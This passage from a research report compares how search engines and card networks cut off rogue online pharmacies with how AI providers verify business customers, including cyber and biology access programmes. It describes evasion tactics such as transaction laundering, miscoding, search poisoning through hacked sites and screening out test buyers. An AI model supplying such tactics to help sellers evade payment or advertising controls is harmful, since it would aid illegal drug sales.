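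The paper also reports that foreign-certified pharmacies gained 81% and 87% in unpaid clicks in the two periods. These figures understate the growth because they treat coefficients from a regression on the natural logarithm of clicks, 0.807 and 0.872, as percentage changes. That approximation is close for small coefficients (0.05 means about 5%) but not for large ones. A coefficient of 0.807 means that clicks were multiplied by *e* to the power 0.807, or 2.24, a gain of 124%, and the coefficient of 0.872 means a gain of 139%. Both gains are relative to the comparison websites and apply only to months in which a site had enough unpaid clicks to measure.

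The extra clicks came mostly from people who already wanted a cheap or foreign pharmacy and scrolled down the page to find one. After the rule, the median foreign-certified site gained about 1,000 unpaid clicks a month from searches for discount pharmacies or for foreign pharmacies by name, and after the forfeiture it gained 2,200. It gained 55 a month from more general pharmacy searches after the rule and none after the forfeiture.

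### Why uncertified pharmacies did worse

Uncertified sites had no such offsetting gain in unpaid clicks. Their estimated change was a gain of 422 a month after the rule and a loss of 387 after the forfeiture, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

The number of uncertified sites receiving any clicks fell from 135 to 102 and then to 70. This is weak evidence that the rule removed rogue sellers, because the researchers chose the sample from sites that already had clicks before the rule, so the number was almost certain to fall. Among the comparison websites, which sold no drugs, the number with any clicks fell by a larger proportion, from 20,226 to 7,353.

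A month-by-month regression gives better evidence. In the last period, an uncertified site's chance of getting any click in a given month fell by 5.6 percentage points more than a comparison website's. So there was probably some real decline, but it was much smaller than the drop from 135 to 70 suggests.

Chesnes and his co-authors suspect that the publicity scared customers away from uncertified sites. Monthly searches for "legitscript" rose from 18 to 1,275 over the three periods, and searches for "nabp" rose from about 6,400 to 24,000. Another possible explanation is that uncertified sites ranked so low in the unpaid results that people couldn't find them. To test this, the researchers compared foreign-certified and uncertified sites that had similar numbers of unpaid clicks before the rule. The foreign-certified sites still generally did better, which counts against this explanation.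 However, some of the comparisons involve very few sites, and the smallest group had only two foreign-certified pharmacies, one of them canadapharmacyonline.com.

One of the bigger gaps in the evidence is that these data cannot detect rogue sellers re-entering under a new name. The researchers fixed their sample before the rule, so it cannot include a seller that lost its traffic and opened a new site in 2011.

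Second, ComScore's click figures didn't measure sales or harm. They covered only visits that began at a search engine, so they left out customers who bookmarked a pharmacy in 2009 and kept buying from it. They also didn't distinguish between a patient who bought a genuine heart drug from Winnipeg and one who bought a fake. A fall of 200,000 clicks a month could mean that far fewer patients were poisoned or that far more went without medicine they needed.

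### How many rogue pharmacies remain

If losing their ads had put most rogue pharmacies out of business, counts of rogue sites should show it. They don't, although the counts are poor:

- In December 2010, NABP had reviewed 7,430 internet pharmacies and found that 96% broke US law or its own standards.
- In November 2016, LegitScript estimated that between 30,000 and 35,000 were active, and that 96% failed its criteria.
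- In September 2026, LegitScript said it had flagged more than 140,000 pharmacy websites as operating outside the rules.

These numbers can't establish a trend, because NABP counted only the sites it had reviewed, and the 140,000 is a running total that includes sites that closed long ago. Recent papers still repeat the old estimate. *Using the advantages and avoiding the risks*, a study of people who buy medicines online, cites a figure of about 35,000 active sites, over 95% of them illegal, from an alliance that campaigns against illegal sellers.

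Still, LegitScript was monitoring a little over 80,000 internet pharmacies in 2016, including legal ones. It must have flagged roughly 60,000 more since then, or about 500 a month. Some may be old sites it had overlooked, but new ones are clearly still appearing.

Among the sites that NABP rejected in 2010, 84% did not require a valid prescription, so they were not all safe foreign pharmacies with the wrong paperwork.

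The list of approved sites has grown too. Rijo (2026), in *LegitScript tops 10,000 certified websites as health ad gatekeeper*, reports that LegitScript has certified more than 10,000 websites, including telehealth services and addiction treatment centres as well as pharmacies. LegitScript did not disclose how many sites lose their certificate. That number would be very useful to an AI provider because it would show how often a business that passes a careful check later stops meeting the standard.

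### Hacked websites and unpaid results

Rogue pharmacies did not rely on honest advertising even before 2010. Many used spam, but few people who receive spam about pills buy any. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Measuring Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011) explains that people who search for a drug by name are much more likely to buy.

Search poisoning is a way to reach patients without buying an ad. Criminals break into a reputable website that already ranks well in search results and make it forward visitors to a pharmacy. To the patient, the link looks like an ordinary search result.

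For *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011), Leontiadis, Moore and Christin collected the results of 218 drug-related searches every day for nine months in 2010 and 2011. About a third of the results were hacked websites, more than 7,000 in total. Their follow-up, *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (2014), covered over 5 million results. It names unlicensed pharmacies without access to ordinary search advertising as typical customers of the hackers.

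This fits the idea that the advertising rule pushed sellers into crime but does not prove it. The first study began in 2010, so it cannot show how common hacked results were when uncertified pharmacies could still get ads past Google. It does suggest that the click data miss some visits to pharmacies. When a search result led to a hacked university page that forwarded the visitor to a pharmacy, comScore may well have recorded a click on the university.

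*Search Engine Marketing and Online Medicine Sellers* (Fittler, Télessy and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal sellers still use these methods. Illegal sellers are also common in unpaid results generally. *The Landscape of online pharmacies in Europe* (Palafox, Fittler and colleagues) covers 9,000 unpaid results from searches for six medicines in 30 European countries. Of the links that led to an online pharmacy, 36% led to an illegal one. The problem was worst in the countries with the strictest rules on selling medicines online. One likely reason is that countries that ban online pharmacies have no legal ones for search engines to show.

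Searches for semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, gave a similar result. *Safety and Risk Assessment of No-Prescription Online Semaglutide Purchases* found 317 links to online pharmacies, 134 of which led to illegal sellers. Those links belonged to 59 sites, 31 of which were missing from NABP's database, according to the fuller account in *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers*.

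A blacklist can't block a bad site until somebody finds it. Search engines avoid this problem in advertising by accepting only pharmacies on an approved list, which excludes new rogue sites by default. They have not applied the same principle to unpaid results. *Search engines could prioritise GB-registered pharmacies to tackle online fakes* (Bone, 2026) reports that Britain's pharmacy regulator has suggested a mild version of it, in which search engines would rank registered pharmacies first.

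### Weight-loss drugs and social media

Demand for semaglutide and similar weight-loss drugs has given rogue sellers a large new market. According to Euronews (2026), an Interpol operation found counterfeits online for as little as $10, and the agency warned that some contained sibutramine, a drug many countries ban because of its health risks. A separate European operation between April and November 2025 shut down 66 websites that sold illegal medicines and doping products, and monitored another 233 platforms. Heise's *SHIELD VI* lists social networks and online marketplaces among the places police looked.

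New York State's consumer protection division warned in August 2026 that many online pharmacies attract customers on social media with fake testimonials and deepfake (AI-made) celebrity endorsements, according to Oswego County Today's *CONSUMER ALERT* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured whether these ads replaced search ads. The sellers may have gone to social media simply because their customers spend time there. There is much better evidence, though, about what happens to fraudulent advertising in general when a social media company starts checking its advertisers.

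### Identity checks at Meta

In December 2025, Reuters described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in a report republished by Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. Customers can buy most Meta ads with only a user account, which requires a name, a date of birth, and an email address or phone number. If Meta bans them, they can sign up again.

A few places, including Taiwan and Singapore, have made Meta verify the identity of all its advertisers. In Meta's own tests, this immediately cut scam ads there by up to 29%, a much weaker result than the near-disappearance of uncertified pharmacies from search advertising. The two figures measure different things, but one would expect a weaker result because a scammer can pass an identity check far more easily than a rogue pharmacy can meet NABP's standards. In Taiwan, verified advertisers still produced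 half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

Taiwan's government reports far bigger falls, of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for ads that impersonate someone. But it also scans Meta's ads with its own AI system and runs a portal where citizens can report fraud, so the falls cannot be attributed to identity checks alone.

Many advertisers choose to show their ads in several countries at once. When Meta stopped showing an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often elsewhere. According to one document, "this would go for harm as well."

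This is unusually direct evidence of displacement, because Meta could observe the same ads moving. But it reveals little about how determined the scammers were, because Meta's software moved the ads for them. An AI provider that refuses a customer does not automatically pass the request to a competitor.

The documents also show how a gatekeeper can improve its measured performance more than its real performance. Japanese regulators had been searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms the library's users relied on, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. As a result, the regulators' searches understated how many fraudulent ads remained. A Meta spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that this was misleading. He said that verification is "not a silver bullet", that advertisers Meta considers verified now bring in 70%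 of its revenue, and that user reports of scams had halved in a year.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion. It also estimated that blocking those who remained unverified could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion based on the previous year's revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta decided to verify advertisers only where the law requires it. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and says it has now covered more than 90% of them.

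Under a Taiwanese law, regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

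## Did card network rules cut off rogue pharmacies' payments?

Card network rules made it harder and more expensive for rogue pharmacies to take payments, but most of the pharmacies that researchers followed in 2011 and 2012 found another bank. Sellers of counterfeit software faced the same rules and almost lost the ability to take card payments. The main difference seems to be that one software company pursued every merchant account the counterfeiters opened, while complaints about pharmacies were less consistent.

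### How a card payment works

When a patient pays an online pharmacy with a Visa card, five parties take part: the patient, the bank that issued the card, Visa, the pharmacy's acquiring bank, and the pharmacy.

1. The patient types the card number into the website, and the pharmacy sends it to the acquiring bank with the price.
2. The acquiring bank passes the request through Visa's network to the issuing bank, which the first six digits of the card number identify.
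3. The issuing bank decides whether to approve the sale. It can see the amount, the country, and the merchant category code, a four-digit number for the seller's line of business. Pharmacies use 5912 and drug wholesalers use 5122.
4. If the issuing bank approves, it sets aside $100 of the patient's money or credit, and the approval travels back to the pharmacy.
5. About a day later, the issuing bank sends the money to the acquiring bank, which pays the pharmacy.

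The patient can still dispute the charge months later. The acquiring bank then has to refund the money (a "chargeback") and try to recover it from the pharmacy. Because the bank risks losing that money and being fined for illegal sales, it charges risky sellers more. Most of the evidence on this question comes from a 2012 study by McCoy and colleagues. According to them, an ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of its sales in fees, while a middleman serving risky sellers might charge 10% or more.

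Fines from the card network have to give banks a reason to care whether a pharmacy is legal, because chargebacks give them little. A customer who wanted Viagra without seeing a doctor, and got it, has no reason to dispute the charge. Visa warned banks in its 2015 manual that a pharmacy with no chargebacks may still be selling falsified medicine, and may even provide superior customer service.

### What a seller loses when an account closes

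If a seller has $1 million in monthly card sales and its bank holds back the usual 10% for three to six months, the bank will be holding $300,000 to $600,000 at any time once the account has been open that long. The seller can lose all of that if the bank closes the account because of illegal sales, whereas replacing a lost web domain costs a few dollars.

The loss is large compared with the seller's profit. Stefan Savage, one of McCoy's co-authors, wrote in a comment on Krebs on Security (2012), a cybercrime news site, that rogue pharmacies kept only 10% to 20% of gross sales. On sales of $1 million a month, the profit would be $100,000 to $200,000, so losing the holdback would wipe out six weeks to six months of profit.

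A seller can limit the damage by spreading its sales across several banks. With four equal accounts at four banks, losing one costs $75,000 to $150,000, and the other three keep working. But the seller then has to set up and maintain four accounts, and finding each new bank takes time. The seller also loses less if a new account is closed, because the bank has not yet held back much money.

An acquiring bank has leverage over a pharmacy because it receives the pharmacy's revenue and can keep some of it. An AI provider has no comparable leverage over its customers, who pay it for access. To get similar leverage, the provider would have to demand a deposit, which honest start-ups would also have to pay.

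### Visa's 2011 rules

In June 2011, Visa explicitly classed both pharmacy codes as high risk, alongside gambling and some kinds of direct marketing. A bank that wanted to sign up new high-risk online sellers now needed $100 million in equity capital and good standing in Visa's risk programmes. From December, the middlemen who handled such sellers had to register too. Visa listed the unlawful sale of prescription drugs as an example of a forbidden transaction and raised its fines, which increased with each round of violations. A bank that kept breaking the rules could lose the right to open any merchant accounts.

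The capital requirement for banks limited how many of them could take on new pharmacies, but it let those banks decide which pharmacies to trust.

Someone also had to find the illegal sales. In 2010, brand owners, payment companies and a White House official agreed on a quicker way to handle complaints based on test purchases. A drug or software company could send its evidence to the card network, which would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to fix the problem or face fines. The bank could contest a complaint it thought was mistaken. In September 2011, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a nonprofit whose members include many brand owners, announced a shared portal for these complaints.

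### Tracing banks with test purchases

The 40 networks that McCoy and colleagues bought from were affiliate programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. An affiliate programme takes payments and supplies the goods, while independent advertisers bring in customers through means such as spam and hacked search results. Pharmacy advertisers typically earned 40% of each sale.

One business can therefore be behind many websites. LegitScript has estimated that there are 30,000 to 35,000 drug-selling websites and attributed them to 2,000 to 3,000 merchants, or about 10 to 18 sites each. Closing a merchant account can affect all of a seller's sites at once, unlike taking down a single web address.

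Over two years, the researchers tried to place 676 orders and completed 429, of which 299 were for drugs and 130 for software. The banks that had issued their cards helped them trace each payment. The researchers found 30 acquiring banks, five of which handled only one or two purchases. Twelve banks handled most of the drug purchases, and the busiest were in Azerbaijan, Mauritius, Georgia, Latvia and China.

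In February 2011, six drug programmes, including most of the largest, moved together from one bank in Azerbaijan to another. Later that year they used a third bank in the same city. The researchers suspected that one payment company was serving all six. If so, closing down that company could have disrupted all of them at once.

Some banks were dropping rogue pharmacies before Visa changed its rules. A Latvian bank closed nearly all of its rogue pharmacy accounts in February 2011, and its parent company said publicly that it had dropped a customer involved in spam.

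The study cannot isolate the effect of the June 2011 rules. The researchers placed few orders between April and August of that year, so they have little data from just before and just after the change. They also used only Visa cards. Mastercard accounts seemed much harder for rogue pharmacies to get, and only a small minority of the programmes had a working one at any one time. A refused order also did not always mean a seller had lost its bank, because some sellers had learned to recognise investigators.

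An AI provider could use a similar method against unauthorised resellers. It could buy access from one, send a distinctive request, and search its own records for the account the request came through.

### What happened after a complaint

The evidence on complaints is better. From November 2011, brand owners targeted many of the same sellers. McCoy and colleagues obtained details of about 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programmes. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

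Sellers did not necessarily disappear when they lost an account. PharmCash, a medium-sized drug programme, had one account in Mauritius and another in Georgia. Both were the subject of complaints in mid-November 2011, and both were closed within two months. PharmCash then opened a new account at each of the same two banks. Another round of complaints appears to have closed those, and PharmCash moved to two banks in China.

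To see how typical this was, the researchers looked at 233 merchant accounts that had stopped appearing in their purchases. For each one, they recorded what happened when they next bought from the same programme. Complaints had preceded 48 of the disappearances, and the other 185 had other causes, possibly including too many chargebacks or a bank's concern about risk.

| What happened next | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
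|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

For drugs and software together, 69% of the next purchases from the programmes after a complaint went through a different bank, and 21% of the cases ended with no further successful purchase. Without a complaint, the figures were 45% and 18%. After a complaint, then, the seller usually lost its bank as well as its account, but it was only slightly more likely to stop taking cards than if there had been no complaint.

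For pharmacies alone, failures were no more common after complaints. Failures occurred in 4 of the 32 accounts with complaints and 26 of the 141 without. These numbers are too small to prove that complaints were useless, but they don't support the claim that complaints put pharmacies out of business. The result is more disappointing because most of the complaints came late in the study, when sellers had less time to recover before the data ended. That should have made failures after complaints look more common than they were.

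The software figures are more encouraging, but 6 failures out of 16 could also be partly luck. The software sellers' statements and actions are stronger evidence.

### Why counterfeit software sales collapsed

At first, just four banks handled the purchases from 13 software programmes. In late November 2011, a major software company began a complaint campaign. The programmes rushed to find replacement banks and gradually began using eleven new ones, while three of the original four disappeared from the data. One of those three, in Latvia, was affected by a regional banking crisis at about the same time, so the complaints do not explain all of the disruption.

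The sellers had little doubt that payments were the problem. One programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed". "OEM" is the trade's name for counterfeit software.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the campaign's success to its persistence. The company targeted every counterfeit software programme and pursued each new account, so any bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. Even banks that specialised in risky customers would not want such a customer. The pharmacy business was bigger, more profitable and more sophisticated, and nobody had yet pursued it as thoroughly.

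Two software programmes survived and kept their banks by no longer selling the complaining company's products. They still sold counterfeit copies of other companies' software, but only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, and the other owners did not organise a similar campaign.

Some pharmacies tried the same trick by replacing Viagra with sildenafil, its generic equivalent. American buyers might not recognise the name, which would hurt sales, but the owner of the Viagra brand would have a weaker trademark complaint. Selling the generic without a prescription was just as illegal. A system that depends on complaints from brand owners will protect patients only when a dangerous sale also infringes a trademark.

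### How pharmacies fought back

Rogue pharmacies began vetting their own customers. Over the two years, fourteen drug programmes held at least one of the researchers' orders until it was confirmed by phone. Some later asked buyers for a scan of their driving licence or credit card. Club-first, a large programme, had sold to the researchers without a prescription but started asking new customers for one, apparently because its operator was worried about test purchases.

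These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began requiring photo ID, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. AI providers should expect to lose some new customers by asking who they are, but not nine in ten, because people buying prescription drugs illegally have an unusually good reason to withhold ID.

Pharmacies also hid what they were selling. When the study began in 2010, close to 90% of drug purchases carried a correct pharmacy code. Visa then singled out those codes for extra scrutiny, which gave sellers a reason to avoid them, and more and more sales appeared under other codes, such as those for cosmetics or groceries. Almost 50% of drug purchases had the wrong code over the last eight months of the study, and close to 70% over the last two.

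Some sellers turned to transaction laundering, which means passing one business's card sales through another's merchant account. Two drug programmes used the account of an online wallet company, and a counterfeit software programme used the account of a car rental agency in Spain.

Hiding sales in this way made the accounts easier to close. A bank might defend a pharmacy against a trademark complaint, but it can't easily defend a car rental agency that sells software. Miscoding and laundering break the card networks' rules whatever the product, so a complaint doesn't have to come from a brand owner. Many banks closed such accounts as soon as they discovered them.

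### How much the pharmacies suffered

The table probably understates the damage to pharmacies, because it counts a seller as successful even if it lost its holdback and spent weeks finding a new bank. McCoy and colleagues reported that the lost holdback could exceed $1 million.

Payment interruptions were also expensive. Savage wrote that the top 10% of advertisers brought in 75% to 85% of a programme's revenue and would leave for a competitor if the programme could not process payments reliably. He added that fees on new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled and that two of the drug programmes in the study had basically shut down by October 2012.

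The manager of another drug programme gave a similar account on a Russian-language forum. He said that from November 2011, Visa had imposed fines of $25,000 for every domain selling Viagra and certain other brands, and that every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. He was explaining to his advertisers why their payments kept failing, so he had a reason to blame Visa. But he also said that some banks had stopped serving pharmacies and others had greatly reduced the volume they would accept, which fits the test purchases.

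Other payment methods were a poor substitute for cards. Glavmed, one of the large programmes, had received about 96% of its revenue through the card networks. Pharmacies that could no longer take Visa tried cash on delivery, bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, but Savage said that American customers mostly would not use them and that sales fell by about 90%. He expected people to use them only for drugs they want badly enough, such as the opioid oxycodone.

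That was in 2012, when few people had used Bitcoin. Digital payments are much more familiar now, so losing card payments may hurt a rogue pharmacy less than it did then.

### What Visa and Mastercard require now

Both networks have tightened their rules since the study. By 2014, banks needed a special licence to serve pharmacies, and Visa's *Pharmaceutical Guidelines Overview* barred payment facilitators from serving internet pharmacies. A payment facilitator is a middleman that lets many small sellers take cards through its own arrangement with a bank, much as a reseller of AI access serves many customers through its own account.

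Visa's 2017 certification requirement also covered telemedicine providers, according to a LegitScript fact sheet (2017). Visa's more recent guide for banks (2023) places online pharmacies in its highest risk tier, along with gambling, adult content, and dating and escort services. A bank needs separate approval for each of these categories. To get approval for pharmacies, it must pass a financial review and an assessment of its controls, and it must then assess itself every year.

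The bank must also investigate each pharmacy, confirm to Visa that the pharmacy passed, and register it before the first sale. Visa waives the registration rule for pharmacies that NABP or LegitScript has accredited. Helcim's *Fees for high-risk merchants*, a payment processor's price guide, lists Visa's registration fee for pharmacies as $950 a year.

Mastercard allows online pharmacies to show that they operate legally without being certified. Its *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires the acquiring bank to register every online pharmacy and verify that it complies with all applicable laws, including those that apply to the pharmacy's customers. Acceptable proof includes accreditation by a recognised third party or a written opinion from a qualified independent lawyer. The bank must check again at least once a year. LegitScript's *Healthcare Merchant Certification* (2018) likewise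 describes the two networks as requiring "enhanced certification or review".

The registration form requires the names, addresses and tax numbers of the pharmacy's main owners, their previous business relationships, and every website where the pharmacy makes sales. An officer of the bank must certify that the bank has investigated diligently and believes the answers. A bank that fails to register a pharmacy can be charged up to $10,000. If it still hasn't done so ten days after a warning, it owes another $5,000 a month, rising to $25,000 a month after three months.

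Registration has also become more expensive. According to Mastercard's *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025), since May 2026 banks in the United States and many other countries have paid $1,000 a year for each registered high-risk seller, up from $500, plus $50,000 a year for a licence to serve such sellers. Since June 2026, Mastercard has also charged 2 cents plus 0.10% on each of their sales.

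These fees would not deter a large rogue pharmacy. If the seller with $1 million in monthly sales took all its payments on Mastercard, in orders averaging $100, the new sales charges would come to $1,200 a month. The licence fee could matter more, because a bank pays the same amount whether it has one high-risk seller or hundreds. A bank with 100 of them pays $500 per seller, but a bank with only one may decide to drop that seller, even if it is an honest pharmacy.

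### Keeping closed sellers out

A bank that closes a merchant's account can warn other banks through a database of terminated merchants. Mastercard runs one called MATCH Pro, and Visa has its own. When acquiring banks in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and most of Asia terminate a merchant for cause, Visa (2024) requires them to add it to the list by the end of the business day after they notify the merchant. Banks in most of these countries must also check the list before they sign a new merchant, but they are not allowed to reject a merchant solely because it is listed.

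Lists like these make it harder for a seller to move to another bank, as PharmCash did. They work less well if the seller reapplies through a new company and lists a different owner.

Mastercard can charge a bank $200,000 for each merchant that makes illegal sales, a penalty large enough for banks to take seriously. If the bank can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it, the charge can be $2,500 a day instead.

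Mastercard also rewards banks for looking for illegal sales. A bank that finds and stops them before Mastercard notices may pay nothing. If Mastercard finds them first and the bank stops them within two business days, the bank can get a 75% discount if it has hired an approved monitoring company and followed the programme's rules, or 25% if it hasn't. On a $200,000 charge, it would pay $50,000 with the larger discount and $150,000 with the smaller one. If the sales continue for longer, the bank gets no discount.

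AI providers might learn more from this than from the certification rules. A flat fine for every bad customer would discourage a provider from looking closely, since anything it found could be used against it. Reducing the fine when the provider finds the problem first would give it a reason to investigate.

Transaction laundering is harder to find than an openly illegal pharmacy. Mastercard's February 2025 rules let banks choose whether to monitor for laundering, although a bank that didn't would get no discount on a laundering penalty. The website monitoring that Mastercard has required for new merchants since January 2026 must include members-only areas, according to LegitScript. This would help with a pharmacy that hides its illegal drugs behind a login, but not much with laundering, because the illegal goods are on a website the bank doesn't know about. A scan of the Spanish rental agency's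 site would have found cars but no counterfeits. The researchers discovered that arrangement only because they bought something from the counterfeiters.

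## What do AI providers check, and does passing predict good conduct?

AI providers ask most business customers for very little information. They mainly require identity documents, company papers and answers about intended use from customers who want the strongest models or weaker safeguards, especially in cybersecurity and biology. Passing a check predicts good conduct only if the check is much harder for dishonest applicants to pass than for honest ones, which is probably not true of the cheaper checks. Providers therefore rely heavily on monitoring what customers do afterwards, but monitoring also misses some misconduct.

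### How OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 applications

OpenAI began with a much stricter system. When it started selling access to its GPT-3 language model in 2020, developers joined a waiting list and needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application to the public. They described the application on a form, and OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or, in some cases, a refusal.

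More than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021, and tens of thousands of developers were building on OpenAI's platform, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That November, OpenAI ended the waiting list but kept the review for applications that would run at scale. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), OpenAI executive Peter Welinder said the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low".

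That is hard to interpret. The review may have kept bad applications out, or few people may have wanted to misuse a model as weak as GPT-3. OpenAI may also have missed some of the misuse.

In March 2023, OpenAI stopped reviewing applications before launch. It said it had been approving the overwhelming majority of them anyway and had become better at monitoring. A largely automated system replaced the reviews. It monitors traffic from applications after launch and flags suspicious ones for investigation.

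A review that approves nearly everybody can still deter people from applying, but an approval reveals little about the applicant. OpenAI's reviewers were also judging a plan, which could be honest, incomplete or false. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that misuse often took different forms from those OpenAI had feared most. The company had worried a great deal about political disinformation, but it also found customers producing spam for dubious medical products. A developer building a tool to write advertisements could have submitted the same application whether the advertisements were for shoes or fake pills.

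### What an ordinary customer has to show

OpenAI now asks for documents only when a customer wants certain products, features or models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* divides the requirements into two parts, and a customer may need to meet either or both.

To verify a business, OpenAI asks for its legal name and address, and may also ask for a tax or registration number. The business may also have to describe its activities or how it intends to use the models, and show that the applicant has authority to act for it. OpenAI may check the answers against official registers and screen the business for risk. To verify their identity, a person photographs a physical government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans or digital driving licences.

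An organisation that fails the check is refused only the services that require it, and keeps whatever access it already had.

OpenAI has tightened its limit on how many organisations one person can verify. When the system began in April 2025, each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025), and press reports were still repeating that figure in June 2026. OpenAI's current rule lets a person verify only one account or organisation and doesn't mention 90 days. Under the old rule, each person could verify about four organisations a year, so someone who wanted 100 within a year needed about 25 cooperative people. Now they need 100 people. This makes it harder to get many verified accounts, but it doesn't help against someone who needs only one.

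TechRadar reported that Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026 through an outside company called Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask customers to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. An individual shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The listed details do not include the organisation's owners, although Anthropic separately refuses companies that are majority-owned from countries it does not serve, such as China.

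Google relies more on its terms of use. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* require developers to be adults who use the API for professional or business purposes, and forbid them to build anything aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. Under an earlier version, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google might also review applications whose developers had loosened the safety settings. Developers accept terms like these with a click, which gives Google grounds to close an account later but doesn't verify anything about the customer at the start.

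Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud service, is equally open to new customers. It says all Azure customers are eligible for most models without registering. They must apply to use a restricted model, or to switch off Microsoft's content filters or abuse monitoring. Only customers with their own Microsoft account team, or those in certain programmes, can apply to switch off the filters or monitoring.

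### What deployers must check themselves

None of these general checks covers the people who use a deployer's product. If a tutoring company verifies its organisation with OpenAI, OpenAI sees one employee's passport and perhaps the company's registration, but nothing about the 10,000 pupils and parents who use the company's AI tutor.

Microsoft passes this job to the deployer. Its code of conduct, in force since 2025, requires business customers to detect fraudulent behaviour when users create accounts and while they use the product. These customers must also test their applications, let users report abuse, and have strong methods of confirming at login that users are who they claim to be. Microsoft can cut off a customer that breaks the code.

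How well this works depends on whether anyone checks compliance. A card network has a similar arrangement with acquiring banks, but it also registers the pharmacies, fines the banks for illegal sales and requires them to scan the websites. Microsoft's code imposes the duty but sets out no comparable inspections or fines.

### Stricter checks for cybersecurity

A model that can find a flaw in a company's software can help the company repair it or help a criminal break in. Providers normally make their models refuse the riskier requests, which also frustrates security testers. Anthropic and OpenAI now relax those refusals for approved customers.

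Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, and the evidence rises with the danger of the work:

- Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Applicants verify their identity or business and describe their security work.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on computer systems to test their defences. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people, and the review should take two weeks but currently takes longer.
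- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

For Red Team Access, a security firm can show a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm at the source, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

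These requirements are much closer to pharmacy certification than a passport check is. A record of finding and responsibly reporting software flaws is evidence of how the applicant has behaved, while a passport establishes only that the applicant exists. Such a record is also hard to fake, because a criminal would have to do a lot of honest work to build one.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI looks at the applicant's identity, security skills, intended work and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract does not guarantee admission. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is for organisations. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

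Both companies deal with unknown end users mostly by banning them. OpenAI does not allow approved customers to resell Daybreak or use it in products for their own customers. It sends those who want to serve outsiders to a separate partner programme. Anthropic also limits its programme to internal work by default. A security firm can apply separately to serve clients if its own staff operate the model and give clients only the finished work. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products too, if their users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept any product in which customers can write their own prompts.

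That last restriction excludes most businesses that people would normally call deployers. A bank's chatbot or a letter-writing tool is useful because the end user can type into it. The strictest checks in the industry work partly because they cover businesses whose users are all known, and they would be hard to extend to ordinary products.

### Stricter checks for biology

OpenAI runs two programmes for biologists. The lower one, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, gives approved organisations fuller use of OpenAI's general models. Applicants must show who they are, where they work and that they are authorised to apply for the organisation. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a cancer institute's application to study tumours makes more sense than a marketing agency's.

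The organisation may then use the programme only for the research it described. It must name someone to watch for misuse by its staff, and it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects any. It also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over use that breaks the terms, which gives it a financial reason to prevent such use.

The higher programme gives access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks for evidence of good governance, including a way to report misconduct and the prompt removal of access from people who no longer need it. The person who submits the form then goes through a government identity check and provides basic information about the business.

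Anthropic had no comparable route for biologists in August 2026, though it had promised one. Anthropic explained that requests to its Fable 5 model about virology, toxicology and molecular design instead went to a less capable model, Opus 5. This rule applies to everyone, so nobody can get past it with a forged document. But Anthropic said it also made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology.

The table compares these checks with the five things a check can establish, and its last column shows whether they extend to the deployer's own users. "Not listed" means the published requirements do not mention the item.

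| | Person | Company | Owner | Stated use | Conduct | Deployer's own users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | For some products | For some products | Not listed | Sometimes | Left to monitoring | Not listed |
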